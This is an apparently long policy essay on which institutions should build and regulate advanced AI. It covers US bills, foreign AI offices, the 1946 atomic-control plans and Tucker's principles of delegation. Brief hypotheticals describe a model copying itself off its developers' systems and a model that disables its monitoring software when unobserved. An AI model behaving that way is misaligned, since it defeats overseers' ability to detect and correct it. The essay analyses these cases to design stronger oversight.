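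Political control can make oversight stricter. Lawfare reported that in June 2026 Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that the government had improvised the controls on Anthropic's Fable model from legally doubtful powers and given the company no due process. It took no position on whether the controls were wise. The White House has also created a Super Intelligence Force, which will include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

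Tucker accepts political control over agencies that are not independent, but voters can hold a government responsible only for decisions they know about. Informal reporting lines and unpublished test results make it harder for voters to do this, because a president could ignore a warning without the public learning that there was one. ABC News reports that some people see an advantage in the new arrangement, because being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

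Moving the center to the White House would not remove the conflict between goals either. According to the same official website, America is in a race for super intelligence and "we intend to win it." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force and is responsible for coordinating efforts to keep the country ahead. Carrigan and Poole's point about levels of government applies here, since the White House has even more goals to balance than Commerce.

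### Three bills that would put a regulator in Commerce

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on the most advanced models, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
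| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No approval and no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have published the most detail, but it covers the July version of the bill, which Rep. Trahan has since revised. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write rules, receive reports of serious incidents and license private assessors. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these assessors. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend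 a model's development, release or internal use. A preliminary order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one.

This procedure addresses LawAI's complaint about improvised powers, but it would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If a commerce secretary hesitated for fear of hurting exports, a department with no interest in exports could not restrict the model because of that risk.

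The bill's definition of acceptable risk also balances growth against safety. A company's precautions are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a literal reading the precautions would pass, even if the company could have halved the risk cheaply. A more useful model could also be more dangerous and still pass. The 1958 aviation law left officials to balance growth against safety case by case. This definition would also leave the balance to case-by-case judgment, but private assessors would judge first. The companies they assess would be their customers, which may be why the bill would have the GAO report every year on whether the assessors remain independent of the industry.

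The commerce secretary would have strong influence over the regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the president appoints every other under secretary of commerce and the Senate confirms them, while the secretary would choose this one. It describes the difference as left over from an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which gave similar duties to the director of the testing center. That draft would have written the center into law with a director appointed by the secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July version of FRONTIER does not mention the center.

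The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, letting the testing center require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues take to include a power to ban fully automated AI research. This power would create the sharpest conflict with promotion, because the department would be slowing the products it is trying to sell abroad. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, though the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

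### Arguments about the regulator's home

The bills' supporters have said more about why AI needs a regulator than about why Commerce should house it. Rep. Sara Jacobs says "No industry gets to police itself" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which does not name a department. Hashim and colleagues judge the bills by their strength and speed, and do not treat the choice of Commerce as a weakness in any of them.

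The practical case for Commerce is that it already has the testing center and NIST's long experience in measurement. Some supporters also see no conflict between testing and growth. A backer of one bill, quoted in Briefly's *Tech bills of the week*, said the center's testing and other measures would "ensure the United States leads in AI-driven innovation and competitiveness" and help people use AI safely. In the multitask model, this means that the two tasks help each other. That is plausible for faults that annoy customers, such as leaking their data, because a company that doesn't fix them loses sales. It is less plausible when a test would delay a profitable AI model because of a risk to people who will never buy it.

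Expertise also depends on money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release will only be as strong as the center's capacity to keep up with every release. The center's present budget comes to $2 million for each of about five leading developers. The institute adds that while there are so few developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by private assessors. That favors the SAFE AI Act's approach, if Congress funds it.

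Other legislators would give these powers to different departments. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September, which would ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* covers a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm. Neither department would have Commerce's export targets, but a new one would have to recruit its experts from scratch. Congressional staff raised the same difficulty in the 1950s when they considered splitting the Atomic Energy Commission.

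Companies are also trying to shape the law. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticizes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers for being much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. If the industry wrote the standard the regulator had to apply, the choice of department would not protect against capture.

### The Energy Department as builder and evaluator

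The Energy Department comes closer than Commerce to an AGI authority because it develops technology as well as promoting it. Its national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and design nuclear weapons. In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which joins those laboratories with companies, universities and 15 federal agencies to use AI for scientific discovery, though not to build AGI. The order requires the department to combine computing power, government data and AI models in one platform.

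Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed giving the same department a role in oversight. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would create a program there to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold the FRONTIER Act also uses. Developers would have to take part and hand over information such as their models' code and weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

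The bill would require the program to give Congress options for overseeing or preventing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization." If Congress chose nationalization and left the Energy Department in charge, the department would own the systems it had been testing. Even without nationalization, it would be testing the systems of companies that supply or work with its own AI program, so a harsh finding could disrupt its research.

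The department has long experience of policing itself. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched across federal agencies for useful models for AI regulation. Among those they thought particularly relevant were the Energy Department's safety standards for its own nuclear facilities, including weapons plants. They ranked agencies by the share of staff with doctorates and by their record of fining very large companies:

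| Agency | Percentile for expertise | Percentile for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | 96 | 98 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 88 | 48 |
| Energy Department | 85 | 16 |

Judging by these figures, the Energy Department would be better at understanding AI companies than at disciplining them. Anderson-Samways and colleagues caution that its enforcement score may be low only because little of its work is regulation. They intended the rankings for finding case studies and don't endorse any agency's approach.

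### Europe, Britain and South Korea

The European Union's AI Office is part of the digital technology department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's January 2024 decision creating the office directed it to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and to support faster development and use of trustworthy AI, partly for the sake of Europe's competitiveness. The office therefore has, in effect, a dual mandate. The AI Act itself also aims both to protect health, safety and rights and to promote the uptake of AI.

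Since August 2026 the Commission, through the AI Office, has been able to evaluate models, order their withdrawal from the European market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office began with separate units for safety, compliance and innovation, but they answer to one director. The AI Act requires national AI regulators to act independently and without bias but sets no similar requirement for the AI Office. The most powerful AI companies are American, however, so the Commission has less to lose from restricting them than Commerce would. Its promotional duty might influence it more in a case against a European developer.

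Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also works to attract AI companies. The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. The agreement made the department a potential customer of a company whose models its institute tests.

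No statute sets out the institute's goals or powers, and it is not a regulator. It tests models with companies' cooperation and can't stop a release, so any bias would show up in what it chooses to examine and publish. Its budget is about eight times the American center's, which shows that a testing body in a promotional ministry need not be weak.

South Korea has the plainest dual mandate of the three. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists protecting people's rights and strengthening national competitiveness as goals, without ranking them. The science ministry is responsible for most of the work on both. It draws up a national AI plan every three years and supports research, training data and data centers. It can also investigate companies that break the act's safety and transparency rules and order them to stop. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible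 amount for a large developer.

In 2025 the same ministry chose five teams to build national AI models with public support. This is still promotion, because the companies build the models. But the ministry has staked its reputation on those models, so it will find it awkward to declare one of them unsafe. The FAA did not have this problem, because it never had to regulate an airline it had picked as a national champion.

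### One body to build and control advanced AI

Some proposals would deliberately combine development and control. In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member countries would ban everyone else from doing so. It would put safety first, keep its work highly secure, and share the benefits among its members.

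The argument for this design is that competition causes much of the danger. A company that pauses to fix a problem may lose customers or investors to a rival that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind another country. A body with no rivals could wait, so MAGIC would remove one of the strongest rewards for speed in the multitask model. Separating the regulator from the builders alone would not remove that reward.

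MAGIC would leave other rewards for success in place. Member governments would want a return on their money, and researchers could advance their careers. The Atomic Energy Commission had a near-monopoly in its early years and still felt pressure to keep up with the Soviet Union. MAGIC would face the same pressure if a major power refused to join. Nobody outside the consortium would have the experience to check its work, because the ban would have stopped anyone else from gaining it. Member countries would enforce the ban on everyone else, but the people best placed to judge the consortium's own project, the riskiest of all, would be its staff.

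*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and others, divides these jobs more clearly than the earlier plan Miotti worked on. It calls for an international commission to oversee AI safety, a joint laboratory to do the research, and a tribunal to settle disputes. The commission and the laboratory could still answer to the same governments, however. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China went in the opposite direction and recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, which would involve the government in building AGI without improving its ability to regulate it.

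Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in December 2024 against merging the West's AGI efforts into one project. They thought it was unclear how a merger would affect racing and security against theft, but saw its tendency to concentrate power as a serious danger. That objection doesn't depend on conflicting goals, because even a single project with perfect safety incentives would give its leaders a technology that nobody else had.

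### The case for the early atomic framework

In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, compare AI today with nuclear technology in 1953, after the Soviet Union had ended America's monopoly. They argue that a country facing a powerful rival and a disruptive technology needs a "centralized, clear regulatory environment" that encourages companies to develop the technology. They credit the framework of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act, under a single federal regulator, with letting America safely innovate and lead in nuclear technology for generations.

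Much of this is an argument for one federal regulator instead of many state ones. A company that must satisfy fifty sets of rules will spend more on lawyers and may build less. But a single federal regulator doesn't need a duty to promote the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also been a single federal regulator, so its record is as much a part of the framework's history as the Atomic Energy Commission's.

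The history gives some support to a stronger version of their argument, that combining promotion with safety oversight helped the nuclear industry grow. Electricity companies ordered most of the American reactors running today before the Atomic Energy Commission was split, and orders collapsed soon afterward. But demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973, interest rates rose, and the accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public. The safety half of the argument is harder to reconcile with the commission's decision on the reactor near Detroit.

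The comparison also fails because private companies now hold the technology. In 1954 the government owned the nuclear fuel and had done most of the research, so companies could not enter the field without its help. AI companies already have the chips, the models and most of the experts, so a regulator has less to offer them in exchange for compliance. They also need much less encouragement to build.

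## Whether an authority that builds and regulates AGI breaks the rule

Tucker's conditions for giving one unelected body several missions are a way to test the design of an AGI authority. Tucker devised them for central banks and regulators, so the argument below extends them to a kind of body Tucker was not writing about. It has four premises:

1. An independent agency may have several missions only if they are intrinsically connected, each one passes Tucker's tests for delegation, and combining them gives materially better results. Each mission also needs its own goals and its own board.
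2. An AGI authority would have two missions, building AGI and keeping it safe.
3. These missions conflict whenever safety requires delay.
4. Neither separate boards nor an enforceable ranking of the goals would settle the conflict.

If all four are true, an independent AGI authority would break the rule. It would also break the rule if building AGI fails Tucker's tests for delegation, no matter how its boards or priorities are arranged.

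### Whether both missions qualify

Building AGI and keeping it safe are more closely connected than promoting airlines and inspecting them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the US government could make a single national AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether to have one. A powerful model could do harm before anyone releases it, for instance by copying itself off its developers' computers during training, and the technical staff would be the first to notice. Some methods of making a model safer are also part of its training. So safety research probably belongs close to development. But people outside development could still decide whether training may continue, because they can judge the evidence without having trained the model.

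Safety also has a commitment problem like the one that justifies independent central banks. A government can easily promise to stop if a model shows dangerous abilities. But when that happens, stopping may mean losing a race, and the government will be tempted to break its promise. Companies face the same temptation. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

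A commitment problem is harder to find in development. Politicians who want AGI need protection from the temptation to build it too fast only if the purpose is safety. They might cut a long project's budget before an election, but Congress funded the moon landings year by year. The promise to share AGI's benefits is a better candidate. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends that countries outside the first AGI project receive major benefits from it, and those countries might doubt a promise that the next government could cancel. But an agency independent enough to keep the promise would be deciding how to distribute the benefits, and Tucker reserves big choices about distribution for elected politicians.

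Tucker also says independent agencies should not make decisions that materially shift political power. Forethought outlines an argument that the first AGI project might evolve into a world government. A decision that led to this would break Tucker's rule, as would one with a much smaller effect, such as giving one country a lasting military advantage.

In a 2018 lecture, Tucker sorted government functions by whether they could ever satisfy the principles for delegation. He called it "sensible" to keep a function that can't satisfy them under political control, and said that giving such a function to an independent agency creates an "unremediable legitimacy problem." By this standard, elected politicians should keep control of any public effort to build AGI, and the argument against an independent AGI authority succeeds without its last two premises.

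The safety mission doesn't easily meet Tucker's test either, which requires policy tools that people confidently expect to work and a community of experts outside the agency. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks no one can yet make a complete case that a model much more capable than today's is safe, and expects that a national project might absorb many or most AI company employees. An independent AGI safety regulator would therefore have a weaker claim to independence than a central bank. Legislators could strengthen the claim by setting the acceptable level of risk themselves and by paying researchers outside the project to check its work.

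### The 1946 argument for a single body

Tucker's remaining condition is that combining the missions gives materially better results. The fullest argument that it would is in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. In January 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known member. They produced the report in about seven weeks.

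The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection. A country that wants nuclear power and a country that wants bombs must take many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what each operator intended. They unanimously concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard, though they still called it a vital part of any system.

The consultants doubted that inspectors who did no research of their own would recognize a new way to make bomb material, because the technology was changing quickly. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but no law of nature guaranteed that later plants would be as easy to spot. They wanted the people responsible for preventing atomic war to be the first to learn of such advances, so those people would have to do the research themselves, including research on atomic explosives.

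The consultants also doubted that good scientists would work as inspectors. One type of uranium plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Their motive would be "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task." The consultants feared that a body that only policed would attract the kind of person who had once joined Prohibition squads, but thought that one that also developed atomic energy could offer its staff pride in a growing field.

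A builder could also make its own operations easy to check. It might leave a uranium deposit in the ground because the output would be hard to audit, or choose a method of separating uranium because it was easier to monitor. Outside inspectors usually arrive after someone else has made those choices.

Finally, a monopoly would simplify enforcement. If only one international body could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning sign, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The consultants thought rivalry between nations made inspection hopeless, and a single owner would remove that rivalry from the most dangerous work.

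They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run all the dangerous plants, and license safer activities such as operating small research reactors. The consultants openly gave it a "dual purpose," to promote the beneficial uses of atomic energy and to maintain security. Its own engineers would do much of the inspecting, often while visiting a licensed reactor to give technical advice. They wanted to leave everything else in national or private hands, and to spread the authority's plants around the world so that no country could gain too much by seizing the ones on its soil.

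### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on June 14, 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), as reproduced by Atomic Archive, still combined the tasks in one authority, which would own or manage dangerous activities, license and inspect the others, foster beneficial uses, and be "the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge." Baruch added that no country should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the automatic punishments went much further than the original proposal. The United States would stop making bombs only once an adequate system of control was working.

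The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, summarized the plan in a telegram that June. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. The UN dissolved its commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body Baruch had wanted.

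No one ever created the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, so the plan's failure shows little about how well a combined body would work and more about whether rival powers would accept one. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that AI researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, although Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the original idea for AI in 2024. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

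### Knowledge without construction

The consultants worried mainly about a government secretly using its reactors to make bombs. They wanted inspectors who also built reactors because builders would be better at catching others who misused them. An AGI authority would need that skill too, but the most dangerous system in the world would probably be its own, and experience building AGI doesn't make inspectors impartial about their own project.

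The consultants saw that the authority would need an overseer. They suggested a part of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, which would work roughly as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget do with American agencies. Such overseers can question spending and priorities, but they would have to rely on the authority's own experts to learn whether a reactor was safe.

Lilienthal soon became the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and the commission's history partly tests the 1946 argument. In 1956, the commissioners approved the reactor near Detroit even though they knew their expert advisers had doubts about it. In the later dispute over emergency cooling, the safety staff lacked information, partly because the development side controlled the research money. Having builders and regulators in one organization did not ensure that the regulators learned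 what they needed to know, or that anyone acted on what they learned.

Inspectors can also gain access to a technology without building it. Hastings-Woodhouse would give an AGI project's oversight board the same access to data centers, information and staff that on-site contractors have. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes auditors who receive regular usage reports from the largest data centers. They could also send cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

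Belfield also assigns the tasks to different bodies. National regulators would oversee large training runs, an international agency would develop safeguards and check compliance, and a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies would build the most advanced models. The international agency would still have a dual mandate, since it would also promote research and share benefits. But it would not judge models it had built.

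The IAEA's record gives some support to both sides. It has inspected nuclear facilities for decades without running power plants. But it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War, the kind of failure the consultants predicted for a body that relies on inspection.

Recruitment looks easier for AI than it did for atomic energy in 1946. Hastings-Woodhouse lists independent research groups, including METR and Redwood Research, where an oversight board could find experts. Licensing could also provide a clear warning sign without a monopoly, because if every large training run needs a license, an unlicensed run is illegal whatever its purpose. Belfield adds that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That concentration would be less of an advantage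 if developers found ways to train powerful models with far fewer chips.

The point about designing for inspection is the most useful part of the 1946 argument today. AI developers might choose a slower kind of model because people can follow its reasoning, and an outsider may not hear about the choice until it is too late to change. That is a good reason to put safety engineers on the development team, but it doesn't justify letting the head of that team decide whether the result is safe enough.

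### "Safe AGI" as a single goal

A defender of the authority can reject the second premise and say that the authority would have only one mission, to build safe AGI, because nobody wants unsafe AGI. This reply is stronger for AGI than for aviation, where passengers bear most of the danger when officials are too lenient. If an AGI authority lost control of its model, its own staff and their political superiors could be among the victims.

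But safety comes in degrees. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster if the authority starts using it now, 2 percent after three more months of testing, and 1 percent after a year. Officials can't tell from the phrase "safe AGI" which of these to choose. Legislators could settle the conflict between promotion and safety by defining safe as a risk below 1.5 percent, but that wouldn't show that there was no conflict.

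Self-preservation also leads people to guard only against dangers they believe in. Someone who thinks AGI is likely to be catastrophic is less likely to take a job building it, so the authority's staff would probably be more optimistic than experts in general. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that, without strong safeguards, the incentives inside a project will favor people with less conservative views of the risk.

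### Putting safety first in the law

Another reply is that legislators could rank safety above development. Taken literally, that ranking would forbid building AGI, just as a similar ranking in aviation would forbid flying, so the law would need to set a limit on risk.

Nuclear regulators use limits of this kind. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a rule that reactor designers must show they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can base such an estimate partly on how often pumps and valves have failed. Nobody has a similar record of AI systems escaping human control, and experts disagree widely about the odds. An authority that wanted to keep building AGI could choose a low estimate without openly breaking the law. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore assign risk estimation to a team that does nothing else. In a 1983 report, the National Research Council also urged agencies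 to distinguish between estimating risks and deciding what to do about them, but it feared that fully separate staffs would communicate less, so it didn't recommend them.

Legislators could rely less on the estimate by making a halt the default. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for its next step. They would do this before and after the main stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. A supermajority of the oversight board would have to agree each time, and the project would wait if the evidence was unclear.

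That comes close to an enforceable ranking, so the fourth premise is too strong as stated. If the head of the authority appoints the board's members, sets its budget and chooses what it sees, the authority is enforcing the rule against itself. If Congress gives those powers to someone else, the ranking can work, but the builder is no longer its own regulator. A more defensible premise is that an AGI authority couldn't reliably enforce such a ranking on itself.

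### Elected control

Tucker's rule covers independent agencies, so a project under a president or prime minister falls outside it. But elected politicians would still have a conflict of interest. A president who has promised to win a race to AGI has as much reason as any project director to doubt bad news. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that centralizing development could make it politically harder for the United States to slow down at the crucial time, because the project would exist partly to beat China.

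Elected control also requires information. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which is about letting AI systems govern, argues that delegation works when legislators and voters can monitor a body, judge its performance and take its powers back. Secrecy would make an AGI project hard to monitor, and success might make its powers hard to take back. Forethought asks what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power, and holding an election every few years doesn't answer that question.

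Making the project accountable to politicians therefore resolves Tucker's objection about legitimacy, but not the older one that people shouldn't judge their own work. How much the older objection matters depends on who can stop the project when its leaders want to continue.

### A fault three months before the rival finishes

Suppose a national project is about to deploy its most powerful model, and intelligence officers expect a rival country to finish in three months. Safety staff discover that the model behaves well in tests but turns off the software that monitors it when it seems to conclude that nobody is watching. Fixing this will take four months.

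Waiting is not obviously the safer choice. Say the faulty model has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, the repaired one 5 percent, and the rival's 40 percent. Assume also that whoever finishes first prevents the other from finishing. If q is the chance that the rival finishes during the repair, the risk of disaster from waiting is

0.40q + 0.05(1 − q).

The risk of waiting is less than 20 percent as long as q is below about 43 percent. If q is 30 percent, the risk is 15.5 percent and waiting is the safer choice, but if q is 60 percent, the risk is 26 percent and waiting is more dangerous. This is an exception to the third premise, because moving faster is sometimes safer.

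The answer depends on a forecast about the rival, and the people who want to continue have a reason to believe the more alarming one. A race can also continue after the reason for it is gone. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having an atomic bomb, but the Manhattan Project went on. The calculation also leaves out other options, such as telling the rival about the fault, which its own model might share, and offering to pause together. If finishing first wouldn't stop the rival from finishing later, the rival's risk would add to the project's own, and hurrying would achieve less.

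The president could stop a government project under any of the four designs below. They differ in who else could.

Under a **single head**, the safety chief reports the fault to the project's director, who can halt work within minutes or ignore the report. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff trigger an immediate halt to training through a designated colleague, who would have no dealings with the model so that it couldn't persuade them not to act. Keeping the halt in place would require a written justification within about an hour, then approval from increasingly senior people. Under a single head, this would give the engineers a few hours, but the director would still decide about the four months. Junior staff could also use this power for sabotage, which is one reason to limit how long a halt can last without senior approval.

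If one body has separate development and safety boards, the result depends on the voting rules. Suppose the safety board has seven members, and three who also sit on the development board, as Tucker's rules would allow, want a project to continue. If continuing requires a simple majority of the safety board, all four other members must object to stop the project. If it requires five votes, any three objectors can stop it. If the law instead sends disagreements to a chair who leads both boards, the design works much like an authority with a single head. The safety board would also need its own staff and budget, or it could lack information, as the Atomic Energy Commission's safety reviewers did.

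Suppose **two agencies in one department** develop AGI and regulate its safety. The head of the safety agency orders a halt, and the head of the development agency appeals to the secretary, who oversees both. The secretary has promised the president a finished model and can overrule the order or replace the official who signed it. Japan had a similar arrangement before Fukushima, but its ministry promoted reactors owned by private companies. The secretary would be responsible for the AGI project itself, so the pressure to overrule a halt could be greater.

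A **regulator answering to the legislature** would be outside the department and get its powers from a statute. In the United States, it could not answer to Congress alone. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, and ordering a project to stop would probably count as executive power. The president would have to appoint the regulators, while Congress would confirm, fund and question them.

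The statute would also have to make their orders binding. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's weapons plants, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can impose binding rules on civilian reactors. The department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but doesn't have to accept them. In this example, a body with the board's powers could only put its warning on record, while one with the commission's powers could keep the project closed for four months. Even that power might not last if the president could dismiss the commissioners, as Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson in 2025.

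| Design | Who, besides the president, could order the four-month halt | Who could lift it against the safety staff's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Single head | Project director | Project director or president |
| Two boards in one body | Safety board, if the project needs its consent | Chair or president, if the law allows |
| Two agencies in one department | Safety agency or department secretary | Department secretary or president |
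| Regulator answering to the legislature | Regulator or Congress | Congress, or the president if the law allows |

### Comparing the four designs

A single head has the easiest access to expertise, since everyone who understands the model works in one organization. An outside regulator would have to hire its own specialists and keep them up to date, perhaps by stationing them at the project. Those specialists could grow too friendly with the people they watch, as an FAA supervisor did with Southwest Airlines. But an outside regulator also keeps some experts outside the project. Forethought points out that a single project leaves fewer people with both the technical skill and the incentive to expose malpractice.

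The case for one body is stronger on secrecy, because each added organization means more people who could leak secrets or be targets for spies. The difference may be small, since a regulator might need only a few hundred people with the same security clearances as the thousands working on the project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key ideas would leak even with security like that at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and that rivals would stay close behind. If Ord is right, combining the bodies would protect secrets less than its supporters might hope.

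**Speed** matters most in the first minutes, and all four designs could let technical staff halt a dangerous training run at once. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions the disputed possibility that an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or minutes. No board or agency could meet in time, so people on site would need the power to halt the run. After that, organizations can pass messages quickly. In 1959 the US government set up a system for urgent intelligence warnings, and within a year the average time for a warning to reach the White House had fallen from nine and a half hours to less than one. Outside regulators might still need days or weeks to examine the evidence. That delay matters when a rival is three months away, but if the regulators agreed with the safety staff, the project would be closed for the repair during that time anyway.

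A single head helps **accountability** because everyone knows who made the decision, but legislators hear only one account of the facts, from the person whose decision they are judging. Two boards can at least record their votes and the reasons for dissent. Two agencies in one department produce two accounts, but the secretary can settle the matter privately before either reaches Congress. An outside regulator can give legislators its own evidence, in a closed session if necessary.

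Legislators may worry that such a regulator would be too cautious, because it wouldn't take the blame if the rival won. They could let the president override a halt in a particular case. The precepts reprinted in Money and Banking require that any power for elected politicians to override an independent agency be explicit in the law, and that the politicians tell the legislature and the public when they use it. A president who continued despite the fault would then have to say so and explain why the forecast about the rival justified the risk.
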